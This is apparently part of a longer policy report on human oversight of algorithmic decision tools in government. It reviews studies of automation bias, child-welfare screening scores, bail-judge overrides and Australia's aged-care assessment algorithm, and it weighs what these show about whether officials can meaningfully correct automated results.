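*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three Dutch experiments that tested for automation bias and selective adherence. Participants acted as board members of an invented school who had to let one of three new teachers go. They saw a short written evaluation of each teacher from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting the teacher's future performance. The researchers told some participants that a machine learning algorithm had produced the score and others that consultants had. They told everyone that the score was 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe.

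The first experiment, in February 2020, involved 605 members of the public, who can serve on real Dutch school boards. Of those who thought the score came from an algorithm, 11.5% dismissed the teacher with the lowest score, compared with 11.9% of those who thought it came from consultants. In the second experiment, with 904 people, the figures were similar, at 10.8% and 9.5% respectively, and the difference could easily be chance.

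The second experiment also tested for selective adherence. For some participants, the researchers gave the lowest-scoring teacher the Moroccan surname El Amrani instead of a Dutch one. They repeated the test in February 2021 with civil servants from ministries, municipalities, the police and other bodies. The table gives the share of participants of Dutch descent who dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher.

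| Supposed source of the score | Public, Dutch name | Public, Moroccan name | Civil servants, Dutch name | Civil servants, Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| Both together | 8.6% | 12.3% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc interpret the public's results as selective adherence, but the evidence is weak. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Here the figure is 4.2% if only differences in the predicted direction count, and 8.3% if differences in either direction do. Most of the gap also came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score. The researchers had expected an algorithm to worsen the bias by making it seem objective, but found no sign of that.

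The civil servants did the reverse and were less likely to dismiss the low-scoring teacher if she had a Moroccan name. Selective adherence appeared only among the public. In the full sample of 1,345, the civil servants were also less likely to follow the score if it came from an algorithm (4.8%) than if it came from a human expert (8.6%). The only result that held in all three experiments was that people did not trust an algorithm more than a human expert.

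The timing may explain the difference, because the civil servants took part weeks after the Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. A third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a government algorithm. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, the gap between the algorithm and the consultants was small enough to be due to chance. The civil servants may also have wanted to appear unprejudiced, since the invitation came through a panel linked to the government. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc favour the scandal as the explanation, but they can't say how long its effect would last.

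The experiments also show little about whether the participants chose well. A score that is 95% accurate deserves considerable weight, yet roughly four in five or more participants in each experiment followed the written evaluation instead. They may have distrusted numerical predictions too much, whoever made them. The task was also much easier than casework, because the contrary evidence was in the same small table as the score and participants had only one decision to make, with no other cases waiting.

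### What a score does to attention

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, is much more pessimistic. After reviewing 41 policies and the research on how people use algorithms, Green concludes that people can't reliably provide the oversight the policies call for.

Some of that evidence comes from experiments by Green and a colleague, Chen, in which laypeople read details of criminal defendants and estimated how likely each was to reoffend, with or without an algorithm's prediction. According to Green, this line of research has found that an algorithm's advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but that people usually misjudge when to depart from it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc add that Green and Chen's participants followed the algorithm more closely when it rated a Black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk. This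 pattern is consistent with selective adherence, but the participants never saw equivalent advice from a human expert, so it isn't clear whether it mattered that the advice came from an algorithm.

Green and Chen later studied how a score affects what people do with a prediction. A bail judge has to weigh the risk of releasing someone against other concerns, such as the harm of jailing a person whom no court has convicted. In simulated decisions by judges, law students and laypeople, Green and Chen and other researchers found signs that a risk score leads people to give risk more weight relative to those other concerns. Green says people do this without realising it. A test of accuracy would miss the effect, because a person may predict risk better with the score and still reach a decision that the policy was not meant to produce. Something similar could happen to Petrie if the red mark keeps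 the official handling her claim thinking about fraud when most of the claim is about how much help she needs.

In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, people monitoring recommendations were less likely to intervene on the least accurate ones, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026). If officials behave the same way, their review will help least when the tool's advice is least accurate.

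### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Studies of officials at work are more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. Green gives a clear example of deference, in which London police using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. But call screeners at a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, behaved quite differently.

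The screeners decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a learned model that gives most reports a score from 1 to 20 based on the family's records. If the model gives a score of 18 or above for the risk that a child will be removed from home, the report gets a "mandatory screen-in" label, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

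After the launch, a technical fault returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, so some of the scores were wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what the screeners did. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, but among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. They had evidently learned from the call or the records what the score had missed. The social workers who visited the families seem to have agreed, because they opened a case for more than half of those whose score should have been higher, compared with 15% of the others.

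Screeners were worse at resisting scores that were too high. Outside the top band of scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no such clear pattern for overestimated cases. Screeners investigated 57% of the reports given the "mandatory" label by mistake, compared with 66% of all reports with the label and about 45% of reports overall. The fault therefore probably caused some families to be investigated, although their correct scores may also have been above average.

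Judges in Maryland made the opposite kind of correction. They received recommended sentences that people had sometimes miscalculated. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research finding that the judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high. For violent offences, they were more likely to follow ones that were too low. One guess is that screeners worry most about leaving a child in danger, while judges worry most about punishing someone too harshly.

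In Allegheny, the correct score means the one the tool would have shown without the fault, and that score may still have been wrong about the child. The study is therefore better evidence that screeners noticed missing information than that they judged risk well. Screeners also weren't ignoring the tool. Among reports that a working tool would have labelled mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it, while the overall rate of investigation stayed the same. The share of investigations that ended without any services for the family fell from 63% to 56%. These changes suggest that the tool helped screeners choose cases, though a comparison over time can't rule out other causes.

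Cheng and colleagues studied racial gaps at the same hotline by comparing the screeners' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child the tool rated high-risk. The county later supplied corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues used it to repeat the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (2022).

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
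|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The screeners did more to keep the tool from widening the gap than to narrow it. With them in charge, the gap was much smaller than it would have been if the tool had decided alone, which the county never allowed, but only slightly smaller than before the tool existed.

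The new data also reversed a finding about accuracy. In the original analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the screeners who used it, but in the corrected analysis it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is better. They also doubt the measure of accuracy, because the screeners weren't trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool.

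### A randomised trial with social workers

The best evidence that a tool can improve on unaided officials comes from a trial in Colorado. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports the trial, which covered 4,681 children in a large county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers there meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. For a randomly chosen group of households, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. For the remaining households, the software hid the score. The model was a form of logistic regression, a technique whose status as AI is disputed in Europe. Teams were free to ignore the score, but their notes show that they looked it up in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

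Grimon and Mills measured the results with statewide hospital records, which didn't depend on how the agency judged its own decisions. They combined six types of visit associated with maltreatment, such as injuries, drug exposure and avoidable emergency visits, into an index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose scores the teams could see, about a ninth of the difference between children who entered foster care during the trial and those who didn't. Hospital admissions involving injuries fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children.

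These results are encouraging but fragile. Chance alone would produce a difference in the index at least this large 4.6% of the time, just under the usual 5% limit. For injuries, the figure is 6.8%, just over it. The researchers chose the six types of visit in advance, but not how to combine them into the index. All six types became less common, though none of the decreases was significant at the 5% level. The trial found no significant change in how many children were reported again or how many entered foster care, but it was too small to provide much evidence about foster care.

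Other results support the main finding. The share of children in the worst 1% for harm fell from 1.5% to about 0.6%, although the researchers had not planned that comparison either. For some children in the group with scores, the system was down when the teams tried to look up the score. Those children fared about as well as the ones whose scores the software hid, as one would expect if seeing the score made the difference.

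The teams achieved this by investigating more of the children who had hospital visits suggesting harm and fewer of those in better health, not by obeying the score. They investigated no more children than before, and no more of the children with high scores. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on the new allegation and on what had changed at home. The model did not use the new allegation, so the teams always had important information that the score left out. A researcher who had only measured how often the teams followed the score would have concluded that it made almost no difference.

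The effects on inequality are less certain. Without the score, the teams investigated low-scoring Black children much more often than other low-scoring children, but with it they investigated both at similar rates. However, the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also shrank by an estimated 50–80%, but these changes could all be due to chance. Earlier versions of the paper reported that the changes were jointly highly significant, a result the researchers have since traced to a problem with a software command.

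The trial couldn't include a group where the model decided alone, because that would have been neither legal nor practical. Grimon and Mills use other methods to estimate that the teams with the score did better than the model would have done alone. That estimate depends on more assumptions than the comparison between the two randomised groups.

### Judges who override

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about human discretion in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of 37,855 cases decided by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. A points-based tool scores how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again before trial, and recommends release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

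A lenient judge will see more released defendants miss court than a strict one, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 144 of those released (18%) miss court or are arrested. If the tool had released the 800 people with the lowest risk scores, 120 of them (15%) would have. The judge's overrides added three percentage points to the rate. The difference would be zero if the judge had ranked defendants by risk as the tool did and only used a different cutoff.

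Nobody can observe how a detained person would have behaved if released. But the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient judges release some people similar to those whom strict judges detain. The researchers used what happened to these released people to estimate how the detained people would have behaved.

On average, the overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. When they overrode the tool, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen at random.

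The better judges had about as much experience as the others and overrode the tool about as often, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they reported giving more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, which the tool left out. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

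Angelova and colleagues compared judges who had the tool with the tool alone, so their result doesn't show that the tool made the judges worse. The same judges might have done worse still on their own, since the paper cites earlier work in which algorithms substantially outperformed judges working without one. The judges' task is also unusually narrow, because the law lets them consider only the risk of misconduct. An official deciding on Petrie's care has to consider things that no single outcome can measure.

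### Following advice for protection

An official may also follow advice without believing it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. McKay (2025), describing the research in *Who decides?*, explains that adding the recommendations changed the judges' decisions even when the risk predictions stayed the same.

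Albright argues that the results are consistent with a recommendation changing the consequences a judge faces for a decision. A judge who releases someone against advice may expect more blame if it goes wrong than a judge who followed the advice. Judges could therefore defer to the software without misplaced faith in it. Elections seem to have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct barely changed.

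Bail decisions also provide some field evidence of selective adherence. Lee and colleagues describe another study by Albright, of a Kentucky reform that set a default bail decision based on the risk score. Judges departed from the default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. Defendants who look comparable in court records may still differ in ways the judge can see, so this comparison isolates the effect of race less well than an experiment that changes a name. But the judges were making real decisions, and had less reason than survey participants to worry about how their answers looked.

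### When the score makes no difference

The largest recent experiment with professional staff found almost no response to the tool. Lee and colleagues worked with a selective American university that showed its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant. They built two similarly accurate models from slightly different historical data, and the models gave different scores to more than 70% of the applicants. For each of 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 cycle, they chose at random which model's score the officer would see.

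Applicants were not meaningfully more likely to get in when the officer saw the higher of their two scores, even when the models disagreed substantially. This protected applicants from an arbitrary choice by whoever built the model. But if the officers gave the score hardly any weight, it can't have improved their decisions much. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters to read, and the university meant the score as a rough guide to which applications to read first. A benefits official's situation is rather different, because the form already shows a recommended amount.

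Lee and colleagues also describe a randomised trial of a risk score in bail hearings, which found little overall effect on decisions. Grimon and Mills point out that the trial involved only one judge.

### Why the results differ

Researchers disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Suppose officials decide 70 of 100 cases correctly without the tool and 75 with it, while the tool alone would get 80 right. One researcher could correctly report that the tool improves officials' decisions, and another that human review makes the tool's decisions worse.

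| Study | Who decided | What the researchers compared | What the comparison can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | Public and civil servants | A score from an algorithm and the same score from consultants | Whether either score improved the choice |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Call screeners | Wrong scores and correct ones | Whether the correct scores were right about the child |
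| Grimon and Mills | Social workers | Score available and score hidden | How the tool would have done alone |
| Angelova and colleagues (2023) | Bail judges | Judges with the tool and the tool alone | How the judges would have done without it |
| Lee and colleagues | Admissions officers | A higher and a lower score for the same applicant | Whether having a score at all helped |

The officials also had different information. The Colorado teams knew the new allegation, and the Allegheny screeners had both the call and the records behind the score. Such information gives an official good reason to depart from a tool, but it helps only if the official can tell which parts matter. The bail judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The report included details that the tool ignored, such as homelessness, but most of the judges made worse decisions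 when they tried to use such details.

Some errors are also easier to see than others. In the Dutch experiments, the evidence against the score was right beside it. In Allegheny, the fault could turn part of a family's history into a zero, but the screener could still find that history in the records. Petrie's missing letter was much harder to notice. The Allegheny screeners seem to have made up for wrong scores case by case without realising that the tool was faulty. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that these screeners had learned the job before the tool arrived, and ask whether staff hired later would do as well.

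Feedback may also affect how officials use a tool's advice. A bail judge never finds out whether a detained defendant would have come to court, and a screener may hear nothing more about a family that nobody visited. The feedback that does arrive is often a single dramatic case. The weaker judges grew harsher after an unrelated defendant's violent arrest, and the Dutch civil servants may have become warier of algorithms after the benefits scandal, although neither event showed whether the score in front of them was right.

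Heavy workloads probably make officials more likely to defer to a tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier studies in which time pressure and complex tasks increased over-reliance on decision support. No official in the experiments described here had to get through forty claims in a day and write reasons for every override.

Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, offer a way to think about that pressure. In their mathematical model, a caseworker has a limited number of overrides and must decide when to use them. With two decisions left and one override, the caseworker should use it now only if the benefit exceeds what they could expect, on average, from saving it for the last case. As a result, the same person could get an override on one day and not on another.

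Pokharel and colleagues then looked at homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers place people in emergency shelter or in scarcer transitional housing. Caseworkers departed from the usual pattern more often on Mondays, early in the financial year, and when places had just opened up in the service they chose instead. The researchers inferred the usual pattern from past decisions, so this isn't direct evidence about a tool's advice, and staffing schedules might explain the Monday effect. But if benefits officials ration their overrides in the same way, the chance that an official questions Petrie's care level depends partly on how many other claims that official has already changed.

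## What happens when the official cannot change or check the result?

If an official can't change or check a tool's result, any mistake in it becomes part of the decision, and the sign-off confirms little more than that someone ran the software. The judges, social workers and call screeners in the studies described so far could all go against the tool's advice, though some needed a supervisor's approval.

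Officials elsewhere face one or more of four obstacles. They may have no legal power to override the tool's result. They may have that power but use software that gives them no way to exercise it. They may not be able to find out how the tool reached its result. Or they may have too little time to question it, or a manager who penalises them for disagreeing. Removing one obstacle can leave the others in place. For example, a new law that lets officials override results doesn't add that option to the software, and an override button is of little use to an official with forty claims to process that day.

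### What an Australian assessor enters

Australian officials have no legal power to override the result of the Integrated Assessment Tool, and the case is unusually well documented. Since 1 November 2025, the tool has set the level of ongoing help that newly assessed people get from Support at Home, the government programme that pays for older people's care at home.

An assessor from a government-contracted organisation questions the older person and records the answers. The ANAO values these contracts at A$1.5 billion over five years. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026), the assessor can fill in the tool on a web portal, in an app or on paper. Officials told a Senate inquiry that assessing someone with complex needs can take up to three hours, and that assessors do about 24% of assessments by telephone (The Medical Republic,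 *What are human assessors good for*).

Most of the answers are set responses that the software can process. Where relevant, the assessor also uses one or more of 11 clinically validated tests. The version the department trialled in 2023 included tests of mobility, memory, depression and incontinence. Assessors can add free-text comments, but the algorithm doesn't use them. An official told the inquiry that the comments were "not in any sense meaningless", because they help the assessor write a support plan once the algorithm has set the level of funding.

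Internal papers in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) describe how the algorithm sets that level. It first identifies what the person can do, then how well existing help meets their needs. Finally, it accounts for "compounding factors", which make a person's situation more complex than that of others with similar abilities and help. A separate algorithm puts each applicant in a priority category, which affects how long they wait for funding.

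The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers but leave out the regression equations on which the compounding factors depend. The auditor's description of the tool as a "rules-based algorithm" is therefore incomplete. The department says it built the algorithm on data from more than 22,000 assessments. If it fitted the equations to those data, part of the tool is the kind of learned model whose status as AI is disputed in Europe.

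Suppose an assessor visits a man of 84 whose wife helps him wash and dress. She records, accurately, that he needs this help and gets it. In a free-text box she adds that his wife is having an operation next month and won't be able to lift him for some time. The algorithm doesn't use this information unless one of the set questions covers the operation. If the tool puts him at level 3 and the assessor thinks he will need level 5, she can't fix this by correcting her answers, because they are already accurate, and the law doesn't let her change the result.

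### A decision-maker who can't decide

Assessors could override the tool during its trials. Officials told the Senate inquiry that the government chose to remove this power in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget, well before Support at Home began. According to the department's November 2025 talking points, section 81-10 of the Rules does not allow anyone to recommend or approve an ongoing level different from the tool's. The talking points make no exception for First Nations people, though assessors can use culturally appropriate tests when they collect the answers.

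The assessment delegate is still formally the decision-maker. If delegates can't change the result, Senator David Pocock asked the department, "What are they doing?" Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary, replied that they provide "a point of check and balance" by making sure assessors have filled in the tool properly. On this account, the official decides whether the answers accurately describe the person, and the algorithm determines the result from those answers.

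Checking the answers is a safeguard, because one wrong answer might change someone's funding. A delegate who finds a mistake after the decision can request a correction within 42 days. But this only catches data entry errors, so it can't help the man whose wife is having an operation. Officials couldn't tell the inquiry how often delegates had challenged an outcome.

An assessor who can't change the result may also be tempted to change the answers, for instance by recording that the man gets no help from his wife. This would not show up in override statistics, and it would damage the data the department uses to refine the algorithm, since exaggerated answers would look like greater need.

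### The case for a fixed result

The department's main defence is consistency. Greg Pugh, a senior official, told the inquiry people with similar clinical needs had received very different help under the old system, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, assessors approved 20–25% of home care packages at the highest of four levels in 2024–25, but in some jurisdictions the share was as high as 60%. He also said some people had received more than they needed, and pointed to the A$4 billion in unspent funds that had built up under the old programme.

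These figures are a serious argument against unlimited discretion. Some regions may have older or sicker applicants, but the difference in need would have to be large to explain a gap between 25% and 60%. Unspent money is weaker evidence that assessors were too generous, because people may also leave funding unspent when they can't find a provider. The department also argues that aged care funding is limited. If an assessor gives one applicant more than the standard level, someone else may wait longer without having a chance to object.

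However, a fixed algorithm doesn't remove all the variation. Two assessors can still record different answers for the same person, particularly if one visits and the other telephones. The department also did not reassess people who transferred from the old packages, saying this was "not practical", so they don't have a level from the algorithm. Two neighbours with the same needs may therefore get different amounts of help, depending on when they entered the system.

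The department's second defence is that it tested the tool. It developed a prototype in 2020, and in 2022 Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors questioned actors playing older people. In 2023 assessors used the tool's questions in 22,002 real assessments. The department says it used these assessments, and more than 200,000 completed in 2024–25, to help revise the algorithm.

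The 2023 trial supplied data for building an algorithm but did not test whether the finished algorithm gives people the right level. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the data for the department. It judged mainly whether the data were suitable for a classification system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25, and it did not examine the modelling. It advised that such a system should run for a while without affecting anyone's funding. Its remit did not include whether the tool would perform well enough to replace a human decision-maker.

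Taylor Fry also found gaps in the data. Assessors had used the depression and incontinence tests with fewer than 3% of the 22,002 people in the trial (at most about 660), probably because most did not meet the criteria for them. The trial therefore provides much less evidence about these conditions than its size suggests. Assessors also rarely used the memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to.

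According to Aged Care Guide, an information service for older Australians, senators heard evidence that the department never trialled the algorithm before introducing it. The department's large numbers don't necessarily contradict this, since it could have tested the questions on thousands of people without testing the finished formula on anyone.

Some criticisms of the tool go further than the evidence. A commentary in Aged Care Insite, a trade publication, points out that each of the 11 tests has its own error rate and argues that these errors compound when the tool combines the tests. The errors might compound, but errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. The commentary's stronger objection is that no studies show how well these combined assessments predict the services people go on to need. Without such studies, neither the department nor its critics can say how accurate the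 algorithm is.

### Complaints and requests for review

An older person who disagrees with the level can ask the department to reconsider within 28 days. By the April hearing, the department had registered about 800 requests for review of decisions by assessment organisations since November 2025. It had finalised 181 and changed the decision in 24 of them, or 13%.

Aged Care Guide gives a larger set of outcomes:

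| Outcome of review | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |

Well over half of these 541 requests ended without a ruling on whether the decision was right. When reviewers did rule, they changed the decision in 132 of 224 cases, or 59%. This doesn't mean that 59% of all the tool's results are wrong, because people with a good reason to complain are more likely to ask for a review and less likely to withdraw. The figures also don't separate mistakes in the answers from cases where the answers were right but the level still seemed wrong. Still, reviewers found fault with too many decisions for these to be a few isolated mistakes.

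The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool among several features of the programme that are "all too often accelerating decline". The others include long waits, higher prices and the contributions people must pay towards their own care. It would be hard to say how much of the harm comes from the algorithm, because a person assigned the right level of funding can still end up in hospital while waiting for it.

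### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an investigation in April 2026 and reported on 26 October. According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. The Ombudsman criticised the assessors' lack of power to replace results, as well as public information that did not adequately explain how the assessors' answers produced those results. The department had also failed to comply with two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations, on explaining and auditing automated decisions.

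The Ombudsman's report is strong evidence that the system has no adequate way to correct errors, but the Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often people received a wrong one. The report also weakens the department's claim to have tested the tool, because the Ombudsman found that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

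The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision if a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation without accepting it, and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. The government expects to open a review route in January 2027 for exceptional circumstances. It has also announced an independent review of both algorithms, due to report in the first half of 2027. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm* reports that the government has set aside A$18.1 million to review and refine the classification algorithm.

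Under the Ombudsman's proposal, the delegate who already has the file could correct a result. The government's separate route for exceptional cases is likely to reach fewer people, because someone has to recognise a case as exceptional and send it on. That would protect consistency and the budget, but a tool can also be wrong about people whose cases are not exceptional.

### Parliament's attempts to restore the override

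The opposition senator Anne Ruston introduced a bill to restore assessors' discretion. According to HelloCare (2026), it would also require the notice people receive to explain how the tool was used, and let anyone assessed since November 2025 seek a new assessment. Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that the Senate passed the bill despite the governing Labor Party's opposition. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised that the government would devise its own form of human oversight instead. Labor later moved to shut down debate on the bill, Aged Care Insite reported, and it stalled.

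In late November 2026, a Senate committee also recommended that clinicians be able to override the assessment algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) says the committee's interim report found that flawed scoring was causing severe delays and forcing people into hospital or residential care too early. That finding goes well beyond the Ombudsman's.

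Yesil Science also sensibly points out that letting clinicians override the tool doesn't fix it. Nor would every override improve the decision, as shown by the bail judges who did worse than their risk scores. But aged care assessors, unlike most of those judges, have spent up to three hours with the person and written down relevant facts that the algorithm doesn't use. Letting assessors override the tool based on those facts would resemble the Colorado trial, where social workers combined a score with an allegation that the model had not taken into account.

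### Discretion in the statute but not in the software

Aged care assessors have an override function on their screens, but the law forbids them to use it for an ongoing level of home support. Australia's welfare system had nearly the opposite problem in its Targeted Compliance Framework, where the law gave officials a choice but the computer system had no step at which they could make it.

The framework penalises jobseekers who fail to meet their "mutual obligations", the activities they must complete to keep receiving income support. In 2022 Parliament changed the law so that officials at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, could decide whether to cancel a payment. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* reports that the new law required someone to consider the jobseeker's circumstances first. According to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully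 by gov IT system*, nobody updated the "predominantly automated" system to match, and it kept cancelling payments wrongly for more than two years.

Suppose a jobseeker missed several appointments because she was looking after her dying father. Before the change, the system might lawfully have cancelled her payment once she had missed enough appointments. Afterwards, an official should have considered her reason and decided whether cancellation was justified. The system cancelled her payment anyway, through a process that never put her explanation in front of an official.

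The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that cancellations under the relevant section of the social security law were unlawful, according to Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman Finds Cancellation of Income Support Payments Under Target Compliance Framework*. The finding applies even to people whose payments an official might have cancelled after considering their circumstances, because they were still entitled to that consideration.

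Services Australia shared responsibility for the framework with the federal employment department, and each needed the other to turn the new law into working software. IDM reports that a separate review by the consultancy Deloitte found the software "increasingly unstable". Even a small legal change can be risky to program into unstable software, but the agencies could have stopped the cancellations until officials were able to review them.

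In an August 2025 press release, *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF*, the Commonwealth Ombudsman urged all agencies to keep automated decisions in line with the law and to continue testing them. The two agencies concerned accepted the recommendations. A second report followed in December, and in *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025), the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations accepted the recommendations that applied to it. The Antipoverty Centre, a welfare advocacy group, says in *Vague and incoherent* that the Ombudsman used those words to describe the government's plan for the people affected.

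### Results that nobody can retrace

Even an official with full power to override a result needs a reason to do so. Australian aged care officials who can't see the equations have much the same difficulty as the Dutch childcare benefit reviewers, who never learned why an application had scored high.

Suppose an equation gives an applicant 18 points, and level 4 starts at 20. Recent falls would add four points, but the assessor has recorded none. A delegate who can see this knows that recent falls could change the level, and can telephone to ask about them. If the screen shows only "level 3", the delegate would have to recheck every answer without knowing which ones mattered. These numbers are invented, but any tool that adds up weighted answers and applies a cut-off works similarly.

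The Ombudsman warned that without more transparency the Australian tool would be a "technological black box". In October 2025, a departmental official had written to colleagues that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was not a black box. Both descriptions are fair, because regression equations are readable, but only to people who have them. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, 20 days before the Ombudsman's report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce people's results.

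Reproducing a result can reveal when the software doesn't follow the rules, but not whether the rules are any good. Someone also has to be willing to run the check. A complaint by a man known as Mr D led to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's report *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025), on why agencies should be prepared to check automated decisions.

### Permission to disagree

Polish employment advisers could legally change the category that the profiling tool gave a jobseeker. The tool used 24 questions on topics including age, education, work history and willingness to work. People in the third category, whom the tool rated furthest from finding a job, were eligible for very little help.

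The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group that studied the scheme, reported that advisers changed the category in fewer than one case in a hundred. Heavy workloads and managers who discouraged changes are a likelier explanation than agreement with the tool, since 24 questions are unlikely to have placed more than 99% of jobseekers correctly. Advisers had to justify any change, but they could accept the category and move on to the next person. Poland abandoned the profiling in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the legal basis for it.

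Australian assessors may feel some of the same pressure over the few overrides they can still make, such as sending someone to residential care. The software prompts them for a reason each time. The department also told assessment organisations that it would monitor overrides as part of managing their contracts and work with them on any that did not follow its guidance. It promised a "supportive and educational approach" while people adjusted, and an agency that pays contractors can reasonably check how they use their powers. But an assessor whose employer depends on the contract has little to gain from an unusual decision. Some assessors might hesitate to use the wider override power if Parliament restored it but left this arrangement unchanged.

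### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without staff

Michigan's unemployment agency shows how much staff involvement can reduce error, and how much error can remain. In October 2013, the agency introduced MiDAS, a system that looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. It sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter, much as Robodebt later spread them over a year, creating false discrepancies.

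When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If the claimant didn't reply within ten days, the system could issue a finding of fraud without a staff member looking at the case. The claimant then had to repay the money, plus interest and a penalty of up to four times the original amount. In 2015, the agency stopped issuing fraud findings without staff involvement.

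The agency later reviewed its fraud findings, and the results were widely reported in 2017. Of about 40,000 findings that MiDAS had made by itself, 85%, or about 34,000, were wrong. Staff had some involvement in roughly another 22,600 cases, and 44% of those findings, or about 10,000, were wrong. An earlier review of about 22,000 automated findings had put the error rate at 93%.

The gap between 85% and 44% suggests that staff prevented many mistakes, but it probably overstates their effect because the cases were not randomly assigned. People who answered the questionnaire were more likely to get staff attention, and their answers made it easier to find the truth. In the automated cases, failing to answer could by itself count against the claimant.

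The 44% is also a poor result in itself. "Some human involvement" could mean anything from a full investigation to a brief look at one part of the file. An employee who had only the discrepancy on the screen, and no reply from the claimant, had little more information than the software used. To find out whether someone had lied, the employee would have had to call the claimant or the employer, or ask for payslips covering the weeks in question.

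## What changes when the tool summarises the file or drafts the decision?

A summary can determine which facts the official knows about, even though it gives the official nothing to override. An official who works from a summary can miss a fact that is in the file, whereas in Michigan the missing facts were outside the file.

Override statistics are very weak evidence of whether an agency's summaries are any good. The agency records an override when Joan Petrie's official rejects care level two and enters level three, but an omission from the half-page summary of her file gives him nothing to override.

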